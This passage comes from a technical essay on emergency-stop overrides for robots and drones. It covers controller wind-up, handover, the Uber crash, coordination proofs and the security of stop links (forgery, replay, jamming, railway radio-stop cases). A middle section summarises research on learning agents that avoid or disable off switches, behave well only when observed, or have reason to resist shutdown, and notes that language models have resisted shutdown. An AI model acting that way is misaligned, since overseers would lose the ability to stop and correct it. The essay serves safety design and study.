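The researchers then cut the communication link in four ways, three times each, while the robot was moving. They switched off the Wi-Fi access point, disconnected its antenna, unplugged the cable behind it and stopped the safety controller. In all 12 trials the robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds.

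These trials show that the permission-to-run principle can work on a walking robot, but 12 successes in a row are too few to establish that it is reliable. They rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above 22 per cent. The balance controller was also working normally each time, and none of the trials tested a stop with a failed sensor, a jammed joint or a crashed program.

Ding and colleagues do not claim a failure rate for the robot's side of the chain or certified safety for the whole chain. They compare the robot's halt only tentatively to a category 1 stop because they have not verified whether or when the robot removes its own power. They leave to a later study the number of false stops, how lost radio messages affect the system, and the stopping distance at different speeds.

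### When the override cannot bypass everything

An override can cut off the whole controller on a drone or a wheeled robot. A relay in the battery line would work just as reliably on a walking robot, but the robot would fall every time it was stopped. A command to stand still avoids the fall but relies on the robot's own balance controller, so the robot won't stop if that controller has failed.

A fail-passive machine can brake as hard as its parts allow, but a humanoid that stops too abruptly can topple. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to put that foot down before it can stand still. The safety distance must therefore allow for a command that arrives at the worst moment in the robot's stride.

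The designer can place the interruption point between the software that chooses the robot's task and the software that keeps it upright, unless one program does both jobs. The override then blocks the task software and sends the balance controller a fixed command to stand. This stops a robot that is walking to the wrong place, but not one whose balance controller is making its legs flail.

A category 1 stop with a separate timer can stop a robot even if its balance controller has failed. The robot receives a command to stand or sit, and the timer cuts its power a few seconds later. Suppose the balance controller works in 99 of 100 stops and the robot can sit down safely before the timer runs out. Then one stop in 100 ends in a fall, whereas an immediate power cut would make the robot fall every time. When the controller fails, however, the robot keeps moving until the timer runs out. At 1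 metre per second with a three-second timer, it could travel 3 metres.

Any remaining fall must be one that people nearby can survive. A 35 kg robot whose centre of mass drops by 60 centimetres releases about 200 joules, far less than a falling drone but more than the 80-joule limit many authorities use. An overhead tether can catch the robot, or a fence can keep people out of its reach. Ding and colleagues likewise recommend limiting walking speed to what the robot can recover from, and treating a fault in the balance controller as a fall hazard that needs physical protection.

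They also mention a learned monitor that predicts whether the robot can still come to a balanced stop, and triggers the stop before it is too late. This would reduce falls, but a cautious monitor would also stop robots that were about to recover by themselves. Its prediction is a probability, not the kind of failure rate that certifiers can calculate for two contactors.

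## How the bypassed controller and the agent behind it react

Many overrides, such as AutoRally's throttle relay, leave the controller running. The truck's computer keeps reading its sensors and sending commands to a motor that no longer responds. If nothing signals the stop to the computer, its software responds to the lack of motion by commanding more power, so the truck may behave dangerously when the operator releases the override.

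### How a controller winds up

A speed controller that reacts only to the current error settles slightly below its target, because it produces throttle only when there is an error. Designers therefore include an integral term, which adds up the error over time and keeps raising the throttle until the error disappears.

Suppose a wheeled robot has a target speed of 2 metres per second, which takes 40 per cent throttle, and can reach 5 metres per second at full throttle. Its controller adds 5 percentage points of throttle for every metre the robot falls behind where the target speed would have put it. The operator opens a relay in the throttle wire for 30 seconds. The robot stands still and falls 60 metres behind, so the throttle its controller calculates rises from 40 to 340 per cent.

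When the operator closes the relay, the robot goes to full throttle. At 5 metres per second it catches up by 3 metres every second, which lowers the calculated throttle by 15 points a second. The calculated throttle therefore takes 16 seconds to fall from 340 to 100 per cent, and the robot drives 80 metres at two and a half times its intended speed before it begins to slow down. Engineers call this integrator wind-up. In this example, even a six-second stop makes the robot restart at full throttle.

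A controller that loses power, as on the Army's drones, can't accumulate wind-up because it restarts with an empty memory. But it also loses its record of where the machine was and what it was doing.

A running controller can lose track of the machine's position too. If it calculates the position from the speeds it has commanded, and it keeps commanding 2 metres per second during a 30-second stop, its estimate ends up 60 metres ahead of the robot. Sensors that measure the wheels' rotation prevent this error, but they don't help if somebody carries the robot clear. Many controllers also reject measurements that differ too much from their predictions, and after a long stop they may reject correct ones. If the controller follows a timetable and the planned position has moved round a corner during the stop, the robot may cut across the corner to reach it.

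### Handing control back

The basic remedy is to signal the controller when the override is active, for instance through a spare contact on the relay. This signal should travel only from the override to the controller, so that a fault in the controller can't hold the relay closed. If the signal wire breaks, the controller winds up but the stop still works.

The controller then has several ways to handle its accumulated error. In the example above, they lead to very different restarts:

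| What the controller does during the stop | Throttle on release | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps adding up the error | 340%, delivered as 100% | Drives at 5 m/s for 16 seconds before it slows |
| Limits the calculated throttle to 100% | 100% | Jumps to 5 m/s, then slows gradually |
| Freezes the throttle at its last value | 40% | Returns to 2 m/s at once |
| Resets the throttle to zero | 0% | Reaches about 1.3 m/s after 4 seconds |

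Freezing works well for a short pause in which nothing changes. If the robot was climbing a ramp at 80 per cent throttle and somebody then moved it to level ground, the frozen value would drive it off at 4 metres per second. A reset is safer after an emergency stop, although a robot on a slope may roll back before the throttle builds up.

While a person is driving, as AutoRally's middle layer allows, the controller can track the person's commands. If the person applies 30 per cent throttle, for example, the controller keeps its own calculated throttle at 30 per cent, so the throttle doesn't jump when the controller takes over again.

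A controller whose output is frozen should keep reading its sensors, because frozen sensor data soon go out of date. In *Defense-in-Depth at the Perception-Reasoning Interface of LLM-Centric Agentic UAV Swarms*, Homaei, Emami and colleagues (2026) simulated drones that collect data from sensors on the ground. When the software rejected a suspicious sensor report, it substituted the last report it had accepted. This kept an attacker from steering the drones, but it raised data packet loss by 79 per cent with one detector and 74 per cent with another, compared with having no defence.

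Even a controller that is working properly should not restart the machine by itself, because a fault may have ended the stop signal. The usual rule is that releasing the stop button only permits a restart, and a person has to give a separate command to start the machine. The research robots, for example, stay locked until somebody runs a script.

In *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, Banik and Hovakimyan (2026) build a similar asymmetry into a mathematical model. The human can try to take control without the machine's agreement, but the machine gets control back only if both agree. Every switch has a cost, such as the effort of working out what is going on. An attempt to take over that costs *H* and succeeds with probability *p* is worthwhile only if human control would save more than *H*/*p*. Banik and Hovakimyan tested the model on a drone holding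 its altitude but have not yet calibrated *p* on real operators. In routine handovers, the switching costs discourage passing control back and forth over small differences. In an emergency, the harm avoided is so large that these costs hardly matter.

A minimum hold time prevents another kind of switching back and forth. When a radio link flickers, a robot without a hold time might stop and lurch forward several times in a few seconds. If the receiver requires five seconds of unbroken run messages before it permits a restart, the robot stays still until the link is steady. The wait also gives people time to step back and the controller time to correct its position estimate. The robot loses little time this way if false stops are rare, but one that stops every 80 seconds, as in the earlier example of bursts of lost messages, would spend about 6 per cent of its time waiting.

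### Two systems commanding one machine

A clean handover assumes that only one system is in charge at a time. Suppose one controller uses the throttle to hold a robot at 2 metres per second while another uses the brake to hold it at 1.9. They can't both reach their targets, so at least one keeps accumulating error. Both may end up at their limits, with the motor at full throttle against a fully applied brake.

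Developers often avoid such conflicts by switching one system off. On 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car also had factory-installed systems to avoid or soften collisions with pedestrians, including automatic emergency braking. The NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, confirms that these systems were designed to deactivate during tests of Uber's system and were inactive at the time.

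Accounts differ on why Volvo's emergency braking was off. Raj Rajkumar, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who studies autonomous vehicles, told the Arizona radio station KJZZ (2018) that the likely purpose was to prevent interference between Uber's software and Volvo's. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports instead that Volvo's radars could have interfered with Uber's sensors.

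Uber's system first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software discarded her earlier positions each time the classification changed. It therefore kept predicting that she would stand still or travel along the next lane, when she was walking into the car's path. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

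The software then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber had added this delay because it was worried that the experimental software would brake hard for hazards that didn't exist. After that second, the software would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision without exceeding 7 metres per second squared. Otherwise it would sound a warning and slow the car gradually. By then about 0.2 seconds remained before the impact. The operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, had been looking down until about a second before the impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

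If the car had braked at 7 metres per second squared as soon as the software recognised the danger, it would have hit her at roughly 17 miles per hour, ignoring the time brakes take to build up force. Volvo's system might have missed her too, but it had its own sensors and software, so it would not necessarily have failed for the same reasons. The developers resolved the conflict by switching it off, but this also removed an independent check.

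Both systems could in principle have stayed active if the car applied whichever braking command was stronger, but false stops would add up. If each system braked needlessly once in 1,000 hours, together they would do so about once in 500. Steering has no equally simple rule, because if one system steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, averaging their commands sends the car straight into it. Only one system can be in charge of steering, so Banik and Hovakimyan switch control between human and machine instead of blending their commands.

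### Protections that disappear with the controller

An override that bypasses a controller also bypasses any protection that runs on it. The controller may have been limiting the speed, keeping the robot inside a boundary or steering it around people. When an operator takes over by radio, the robot may accept a command that its own software would have refused, such as driving into a wall. After a power cut, a robot that is still rolling cannot steer around anyone.

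Designers can place the most important protections closer to the motors than the interruption point. A bumper switch wired directly to the brakes works whoever is driving. But it can prevent a rescue if a robot has pinned somebody against a shelf and the pressed bumper keeps the operator from backing the robot away. The operator then needs a way to bypass the bumper at low speed.

The override may also endanger neighbouring robots whose plans depend on the stopped one moving. Some systems plan an exact timetable for every robot. *Priority-based coordination of mobile robots* (Gregoire, 2014) describes one in which a central computer reserves parts of a junction for particular vehicles at particular times. This is safe only if every vehicle keeps to its reservation. Suppose one robot has the junction reserved from second 10 to second 12 and another has it from second 13. If an override stops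 the first robot in the junction at second 11, the second robot's reservation still allows it to enter at second 13.

Gregoire's alternative assigns only the order in which robots pass through the junction. Each robot then adjusts its speed to preserve that order, so an unexpected delay doesn't invalidate the plan.

A short proof shows why such a rule can prevent collisions when robots brake. Suppose the paths of robots A and B cross, A goes first, and neither robot can reverse. B must always satisfy one condition: if both robots braked as hard as they could from that moment, B would stop short of the crossing unless A had already cleared it. B drives on only if the condition will still hold a moment later even if A brakes in the meantime. Otherwise, B brakes. Braking always keeps the condition true, because the condition allowed for both robots braking, and if A keeps moving it only clears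 the crossing sooner. So if the condition holds at the start, it holds at every later moment.

If an override stops A, B can therefore still stop in time. If an override stops B, B comes to rest before the crossing or passes through it after A has left. If a general stop makes both robots brake, the condition covers that case directly. The same argument applies to every pair of robots in a larger group.

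The proof depends on the brakes, because if B loses power and has no spring-closed brakes, it may roll into the crossing while A is there. The robots also need data on each other's positions, or must assume the worst case when they lack it. The proof does not guarantee that traffic will keep moving. If A stops in the crossing, B and every robot behind it wait until somebody moves A, so one false stop can halt a whole warehouse.

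### Agents that learn to avoid the stop

A speed controller responds to a stop by increasing its throttle command. An agent that learns may instead change its behaviour so that people stop it less often, because a stop usually reduces its reward. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, receives a number as a reward, and becomes more likely to choose actions that lead to more reward.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. The designers want it to prefer the outdoor work. But it rains half the time, and a person then has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Because of these shutdowns, the outdoor work earns an average of only 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors.

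Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions during learning don't change what it eventually learns. In the long run, it should choose actions as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. They model an interruption as temporarily replacing the agent's choice of action with another, such as "stand still". Whether this distorts the learning depends on how the agent updates its estimates.

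Q-learning and Sarsa are two common methods that differ in one term. Both keep an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total future reward from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each action, both compare the estimate with the reward *r* just received plus the value of the next situation *s*′, multiplied by a discount factor *γ* because later rewards count for less:

- Q-learning uses *r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), the value of the best action available next.
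- Sarsa uses *r* + *γQ*(*s*′, *a*′), where *a*′ is the action that the agent actually takes next.

If an operator forces the next action, Q-learning still updates its estimates using the action with the highest estimated value. Sarsa uses the forced action instead, so any reward lost to the interruption lowers its estimates.

Orseau and Armstrong illustrate the effect with an agent whose discount factor is one half. In the first situation, the agent can take a safe action that earns 0.9 and leaves it where it is. Repeated forever, this is worth 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.225 + ... = 1.8. The agent can also take an action that earns 1 and leads to a second situation, where it can again earn 1. Without interruptions, this route is worth 2, so it is better.

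Now an operator interrupts the agent half the time in the second situation and forces an action that earns nothing. Even with no later interruptions, the forced action would be worth at most 0 + ½ × 2 = 1 instead of 2. Sarsa therefore values the route at no more than 1 + ½ × 1.5 = 1.75, which is less than 1.8, so it learns to avoid the place where the operator interrupts it. Q-learning still values the route at 2. Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by having it calculate with an action drawn from its own policy, even when an operator has forced a different one.

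The proofs in Orseau and Armstrong's "Safely Interruptible Agents" describe how agents behave after unlimited learning. For Q-learning and Sarsa, they assume that there are finitely many situations and that the agent can get from any one to any other. Orseau and Armstrong do not know whether every kind of learning algorithm can be repaired so easily.

The proofs also require the stop button to fail sometimes, because if every press worked, an agent might never explore some situations enough to learn their value. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let each press take effect with a probability that rises towards 1. In one of their schedules, the agent ignores a fraction *c*/log *t* of presses after *t* steps, where *c* is at most 1. With *c* = 1, it would still ignore 7 per cent of presses after a million steps. This may be harmless in a simulation, but a real robot would be missing stops by design.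 An override that always works is preferable there, even if the agent learns its task less well.

### What the learner records

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) tested several learning methods on a small grid where a supervisor could prevent the agent from moving unless the agent first disabled its off switch. After 100 million training steps, Q-learning and one repaired version of Sarsa left the switch alone. Ordinary Sarsa disabled it, as did an evolution strategy, which varies the agent's whole behaviour and keeps whatever earns the most reward.

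Ignoring interference has a drawback. In a second test, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but drinking made many of its later moves random. The two methods that left the off switch alone drank the whisky because they also ignored this change to their actions. Ordinary Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided it. On a real robot, a learner that ignores operator stops in this way might also fail to notice that it was damaging its own motors.

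The difference depends on which action the learner records. Langlois and Everitt point out that if the learner records the action it chose, instead of the one that took effect, even Q-learning takes the interference into account, because it learns the consequences as part of how the world works.

In an out-of-band override, a relay below the controller stops the motors, but the learning software gets no signal that its command was overridden. The software records "drive forward" with no reward and lowers its estimate of the value of driving forward in that place. In the two-situation example, Q-learning would then also value the interrupted route at no more than 1.75 and choose the safe action. The signal that prevents wind-up could prevent this too, by letting the learning software record "stand still" while the override is active.

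Orseau and Armstrong warn that simply deleting the interrupted periods from the training data is likely to introduce its own bias. In the warehouse, for example, it could leave the robot with no data about the rain.

### Moving the agent into a virtual world

Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, propose hiding the stop from the agent. When somebody presses the stop button, the physical robot halts and accepts remote control. At the same time, the agent's sensor inputs switch to a simulation of the same place, and its commands go to a simulated robot. The agent continues its task there and keeps earning reward, so it has no lost reward to learn from.

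Returning control to the agent is harder, because the operator may have driven the real robot somewhere else. If the agent resumed control there, it would lose reward on the way back to its task and could still learn that the button reduces its reward. Riedl and Harrison therefore copy the agent, turn off learning in the copy, and let the copy drive the real robot back. The original stays in the simulation until the copy reaches a situation with the highest reward the agent has ever seen, and then takes over the robot.

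They tried this on a grid where the agent earned 10 points for each step in a goal cell and lost 1 point for each step elsewhere. A simulated human walked around and pressed a button, after which the agent ended up away from the goal. The agent could go to the button and disable it. Each trial lasted 1,000 steps, and training took 10,000 trials:

| Test | Points per trial | Does the agent disable the button? |
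|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 9,967 | No |
| Interruptions begin after training | 5,655 | No |
| Interruptions during training | 9,945 | Yes |
| Virtual world with gradual hand-back | 9,967 | No |
| Virtual world with immediate hand-back | 9,758 | No, but it loses reward |

When the agent was interrupted during training, it took a detour to disable the button because it lost only 22 points a trial by doing so. With the virtual world and gradual hand-back, it earned the maximum score even though the robot spent 263 steps away from its task. Immediate hand-back was fragile. When Riedl and Harrison moved the button by one cell and removed the penalty for being away from the goal, the agent disabled the button every time with immediate hand-back, but not with gradual hand-back.

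A street or a warehouse is harder to simulate perfectly than a grid. The agent may learn to avoid the button if its task is harder in the simulation than in reality, or to seek interruptions if the task is easier in the simulation. Riedl and Harrison haven't proved that the method works in general, and they offer no guarantee for an agent that can inspect or change the circuits that redirect its data.

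A more immediate objection also applies to physical robots. The operator pressed the button because the robot was doing something dangerous, and the copy drives it back using the policy that caused the danger. The original learns nothing from the stop. Safe interruptibility has the same limitation, because it keeps stops from affecting what the agent learns.

### Treating a stop as information

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) takes the opposite approach and has the robot treat the human's decision as evidence about its own plan. The paper models a robot that aims to benefit a human but is uncertain how. The robot can carry out its plan at once and bypass the off switch, switch itself off, or announce the plan and let the human decide whether to allow it.

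Suppose the robot estimates a 60 per cent chance that its plan is worth +10 to the human and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Deferring to a human who never makes mistakes is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, because the human allows the good plan and stops the bad one. The robot therefore does best by leaving the off switch working.

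In "The Off-Switch Game", Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational human, and that it strictly gains if it thinks its plan could be either good or bad. The robot in the game accepts the off switch because doing so serves its own goal.

The human may make mistakes, however. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e* whether the plan is good or bad, deferring is worth 6(1 − *e*) − 8*e*, or 6 − 14*e*. This falls to 0 when *e* is about 43 per cent, and above that the robot does better to switch itself off. A robot that is more confident in its plan has less to gain from deferring:

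| Chance that the plan is good | Acting at once | Deferring to an error-free human | Deferring stops being best when the human errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% of the time |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% of the time |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% of the time |

In the last two cases, the robot's best alternative to deferring is to act, so a confident robot facing a careless operator has a reason to disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that this is sometimes right. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch. But a robot may be confident and wrong, and the calculation uses the robot's own estimate of its confidence.

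They also consider a human who errs less often when more is at stake. Suppose, for example, that the human wrongly stops 27 per cent of good plans but wrongly allows only 12 per cent of bad ones. Deferring is then still worth about 3.4 in the 60 per cent case.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes how designers have to balance a robot's uncertainty about what a fallible human wants. With too little uncertainty, the robot has less incentive to let that human switch it off, and with too much, it keeps asking for permission and gets little done.

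The argument also holds only if stops depend on whether the plan is good. A stop caused by lightning gives the robot no information about the plan, and neither does a watchdog stop triggered when a steel rack blocks the radio signal. If most stops come from radio link problems and the robot can't distinguish them from other stops, it has little reason to treat any stop as a correction. The receiver could help by reporting whether the operator pressed the button or the signal was lost.

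### Does a separate channel make cooperation unnecessary?

An out-of-band override seems to avoid all these problems, because a relay in the battery line works regardless of what the agent has learned. This argument is strong for ordinary robots, because most can't reach their own relay, and a robot that stops learning before it is put into use can't learn from being shut off later. In Riedl and Harrison's grid, the agent that was interrupted only after training never disabled the button, even though it lost over 4,000 points a trial.

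But a separate channel guarantees only that the stop works once somebody triggers it and the command arrives. An agent that keeps learning can influence whether either happens. Without touching its off switch, the warehouse robot learned to stay where nobody had a reason to use it, and neglected the more important work as a result.

With a command-to-stop override, a learning robot may come to prefer places with poor reception, because stop commands fail there and it may earn more reward. It would not need to know anything about radio to learn this. A permission-to-run override stops the robot in those places, so it learns to stay within range. This is another reason to choose permission-to-run for a learning robot that is safe without power.

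An agent can also learn to behave well only under observation. Langlois and Everitt gave agents a task with a loophole that earned extra reward. Before an agent acted in the real setting, a supervisor ran its policy in a simulation and intervened if it used the loophole there. Training with an evolution strategy produced a policy that did the task properly in the simulation but used the loophole in the real setting. The supervisor could still stop the agent but saw no reason to in the simulation. Language models have also resisted shutdown in some experiments.

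The blog Conscious Entities describes a hypothetical paper-clip factory whose control system routes its power around the switches, or arranges the work so that any stop would be catastrophic. The agent can do the second without tampering with anything. In the earlier example, where a runaway was 99 times as harmful as a needless stop, a suspicion of 1 per cent justified stopping the drone. If the drone has learned to fly over crowds, where a needless stop would do as much harm as a runaway, the operator should not use the relay until the suspicion reaches 50 per cent, even though the relay still works.

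A robot may learn to avoid places where operators have stopped it. Designers can limit this by fixing its permitted routes outside the learning software and by checking whether its routes change after several stops. A robot that starts to avoid those places may have learned to avoid the danger or only the operators. Somebody has to look at how it behaves elsewhere to find out which.

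## False stop commands, replay and jamming

An out-of-band override acts at once and bypasses the controller's checks, so an attacker who can send a valid stop command doesn't need to compromise anything else on the machine. A flight controller might reject an in-band command to switch off the motors at 100 metres, but a relay in the battery line would cut the power without checking the altitude. Some of the features that make an override dependable also make it a better target. Nobody can reverse a latching stop by radio, and a receiver with very little software has fewer faults but also fewer ways to detect a suspicious command.

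### Forgery, replay, jamming and stolen keys

In a forgery, also called spoofing, the attacker composes a message that the receiver accepts as genuine. In a replay, the attacker records a genuine message and sends it again later, which can work even if the attacker can't read it. Jamming floods the link with noise so genuine messages don't get through. An attacker who steals the secret key that protects the link can compose messages that pass every check.

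The resulting error depends on the design of the link:

| Attack | Command-to-stop | Permission-to-run |
|---|---|---|
| Forgery | False stop, from a forged stop message | Missed stop, because forged run messages keep the machine moving after the operator presses the button |
| Replay | False stop, from an old stop message | Missed stop, from old run messages |
| Jamming | Missed stop | False stop |
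| Stolen key | False stop | Missed stop |

Many permission-to-run systems also have an explicit stop message, which an attacker could forge or replay to cause a false stop. But the message also makes it harder to cause a missed stop. If the stop latches, an attacker who forges run messages must also keep the stop message from arriving.

Cryptography can prevent forgery and replay but not jamming. Jamming can therefore still cause missed stops on a well-protected command-to-stop link and false stops on a well-protected permission-to-run link.

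### Polish trains and the radio-stop signal

Polish trains carry receivers for an emergency signal called radio-stop. Industrial Cyber's *Cyber hackers target Polish rail network, cause operational disruptions* explains that the signal only triggers the emergency brakes of trains within range and cannot change signals or routes. The analogue receivers don't check who is transmitting, so anyone with a suitable radio can stop every train nearby, whether they are railway staff who see a danger or outsiders.

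Over the last weekend of August 2023, false signals stopped or delayed nearly 100 trains in at least four regions of Poland, according to Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023). Police arrested two men in the eastern city of Białystok. One was a serving police officer, and his commander suspended him, according to Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023). The false signals continued after the arrests and stopped 25 passenger trains in four regions the following Tuesday, according to TVN24's *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms*.

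The head of PKP PLK, the company that runs the tracks, said in a statement published in Radio Kraków's *PKP PLK nieuzasadnione użycie sygnałów radio-stop nie generuje zagrożeń dla ludzi* that radio-stop had prevented many dangerous events, and that its misuse was fairly common but never endangered anybody. False signals delayed passenger trains by from less than a minute to a little over ten minutes. Digital equipment would greatly reduce the misuse but would cost about 200 million złoty, and train operators would have to pay most of it. PKP PLK had planned to replace the equipment gradually while it installed a new radio network, but decided to do it much faster.

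The original plan was defensible. Industrial Cyber puts the usual number of misuses at several hundred a year. If new equipment prevented 300 a year for ten years, each prevented incident would cost about 67,000 złoty, which is a lot for a delay of a few minutes. A train is also fail-passive, so a false stop usually leaves it in a safe state. But this reasoning assumes that false stops are scattered, like equipment faults. Attackers can cause many at once and choose the time, for example during an evacuation or a military transport, when even short delays matter much more.

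### Brake commands on American freight trains

American freight trains carry a radio device on the last wagon that reports to the locomotive and can apply the rear brakes on command. In July 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned in *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol* that messages between the device and the locomotive have a checksum but no adequate authentication, so an attacker with the right radio equipment could send brake commands.

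CISA warns that such commands could stop the train suddenly or cause its brakes to fail. One attack could therefore cause a false stop and leave the crew less able to stop the train later. The attacker has to be within radio range, and CISA had received no reports of an actual attack as of September 2025.

The flaw is in the protocol that all the manufacturers share. Siemens, which makes some of the devices, plans no software fix and refers operators to CISA's general advice. Much of that advice concerns firewalls and remote internet access, and following it would not block a forged radio message. The Association of American Railroads is working on new equipment and a new protocol. A locomotive has to work with the device on whichever train it pulls, so one railway can't easily switch alone. PKP PLK faces a similar difficulty in Poland, where every company that runs trains has to replace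 its equipment.

### Remote controls for cranes

The handheld radio controls that workers use to operate cranes and other heavy machines in factories and on building sites have similar weaknesses. *A Security Evaluation of Industrial Radio Remote Controllers* (Maggi, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) describes five kinds of attack: replaying recorded commands, forging new ones, misusing the emergency stop, pairing a machine with the attacker's own control, and reprogramming the equipment. By repeating the stop command, an attacker could keep a crane out of use for as long as the transmission lasted.

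The stop button on a crane's remote control normally uses the same radio link as the movement commands, so it is not an out-of-band override. An attacker who can forge the stop command can often forge a movement command too. With a separate stop receiver, a forged message to that receiver could stop the crane but not steer it, because the receiver would have no connection to the steering.

### Checking that a command is genuine

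The first step in protecting a stop command is to put the same secret key in the transmitter and the receiver. The transmitter uses the key to calculate an authentication code for each message, and the receiver uses it to check the code. The code works like a checksum, except that nobody can calculate a valid one without the key. The message doesn't have to be secret, because knowing that the operator is sending "stop" isn't enough to forge the command.

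An attacker without the key can only guess the code. A 32-bit code, the length Beuster and colleagues used in their wireless stop button, has about 4.3 billion possible values. At ten random guesses a second, an attacker would make 36,000 guesses in an hour and have a 36,000/2³² chance of success, or about 8 in a million. Over a year, the chance would be about 7 per cent. A 16-bit code would be far too short, because the attacker would have a 42 per cent chance of success within the first hour.

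A fleet gives the attacker more chances. If 1,000 robots within range each have a different key, every guess is tested against all of them, and the chance of stopping at least one within the hour rises to about 0.8 per cent.

A longer code is a better defence against guessing than making the receiver ignore all messages for a minute after several wrong codes. With 64 bits, the chance of a correct guess within an hour is about 2 in a million billion. With a lockout, an attacker could send wrong codes on purpose so that the receiver ignores a real stop command. The receiver can still report wrong codes to the operator without locking.

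### Preventing replay

A recorded message already contains a valid authentication code, so the code alone doesn't prevent replay. The usual remedy is to number the messages, as factory safety protocols do with sequence numbers. The receiver accepts a message only if its number is higher than that of the last message it accepted. The authentication code also covers the number, so an attacker can't change it without invalidating the code.

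The transmitter and receiver must both keep the counter's value when they lose power. If the receiver loses it, old recordings become valid again. If the transmitter restarts from zero after a battery change, the receiver rejects the operator's stop commands until the count catches up. The counter must also be long enough not to repeat while the key is in use. At ten messages a second, a 16-bit counter repeats after less than two hours and a 32-bit counter after 13.6 years.

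A counter alone doesn't reveal a delay, so an attacker could hold back a run message and release it after the operator has pressed stop. With a time stamp, the receiver can reject any message more than, say, two seconds old. But the transmitter's and receiver's clocks then have to agree. If one gains 20 millionths of a second per second and the other loses as much, they will differ by two seconds after about 14 hours, and the receiver may start to reject genuine stops. Satellite navigation signals could keep the clocks synchronized, but an attacker can jam or fake those too.

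The OPC Foundation's scheme, in which the machine requests every message and checks the number in the reply, needs no synchronised clocks, but it does need a two-way link. Losing either direction stops the machine in a permission-to-run design, but could block the stop in a command-to-stop design. Drone builders who want command-to-stop may therefore prefer time stamps with a generous limit on message age. A replayed stop command would still work, but only for a few seconds after the operator sent the original.

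### A lost key in an emergency

Each check that the receiver runs on a stop command can also cause it to reject a genuine one. If a transmitter breaks during an emergency and the spare has no key or an outdated one, the operator can't stop the machine, even though the radio, battery and relay all work.

Suppose an operator needs to stop a drone once every ten years, and the keys don't match on 1 per cent of those occasions. Authentication then causes one missed stop every 1,000 years on average. If a runaway is 99 times as harmful as a needless stop, as in the earlier example, authentication is worthwhile when it prevents more than about one forged stop every ten years. A test before each flight would find most mismatches. If it reduced them to 0.1 per cent, preventing one forged stop a century would be enough.

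The comparison probably understates the value of authentication, because it assumes that a forged stop does the same harm as an accidental one. An attacker can do more harm by waiting until the drone is over a crowd before sending the stop command.

For a robot that is safe without power, a designer could instead accept stop commands from anybody and require a key only for run messages and restarts. The red emergency buttons on factory machines work this way, because anyone who sees a danger should be able to press one. But a person must be next to the machine to press its button, while a radio command can come from outside the building. Polish trains use a radio-stop command that needs no key on a large scale. Drivers can therefore never be locked out of it, but the railway accepts hundreds of false stops a year in return.

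### One key for a whole fleet

If all the robots share one key, any transmitter that has it can stop any robot, and one message can stop them all. But an attacker who extracts the key from one stolen robot can send valid commands to the entire fleet.

Suppose a company has 500 robots, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that somebody steals it and extracts its key. If every robot has its own key, the company can expect one exposed robot every two years. If they all share one key, there is a 39 per cent chance each year that all 500 become exposed.

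If each of the 500 robots has its own key, the transmitter has to store 500 keys and send 500 messages to stop them all. At 10 milliseconds per message, this takes five seconds, during which the last robot could travel 10 metres at 2 metres per second. One compromise is to use a shared key for pausing the robots and separate keys for removing their power. An attacker who steals the shared key can then interrupt the work but can't make the robots drop their loads or lock their brakes.

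Digital signatures avoid most of this problem. The transmitter signs each message with a private key, and the robots check the signature with a public key that cannot create signatures. Someone who takes a robot apart therefore finds nothing that would help forge a command. A typical signature is 64 bytes, compared with four for a 32-bit authentication code, so it takes longer to send over a slow radio and is more likely to arrive damaged. The transmitter's private key also becomes more valuable, so its owner may want to keep it in a tamper-resistant chip or split it among several people.

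Keys also have to be replaceable, because transmitters get lost and employees leave. If a company changes the key on its 500 robots while ten are switched off, those ten will reject the next stop command sent with the new key. The receivers can accept both keys during a changeover, but a thief can then use the old key until the changeover ends. After a theft, it is safer to withdraw the old key at once and keep any robot that missed the change out of service. A test stop on every robot shows whether the new key works.

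### From tones to encrypted commands on rocket ranges

A forged command can do the most damage where the override sets off explosives. Older command destruct receivers on American rockets respond to particular combinations of audio tones. The combinations are not secret, so a powerful enough transmitter could imitate them. The ranges reduce this risk by transmitting to the rocket continuously at high power, which makes it hard for a weaker signal to reach the receiver. For the Space Shuttle and some other large rockets, the ranges used longer, secret sequences of tones.

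A secret destruct sequence that is valid for only one flight needs little protection against replay, because the first genuine destruct command ends the flight. The sequence stays secret only if the crew never transmits it in a test, so the final radio check has to use a different command.

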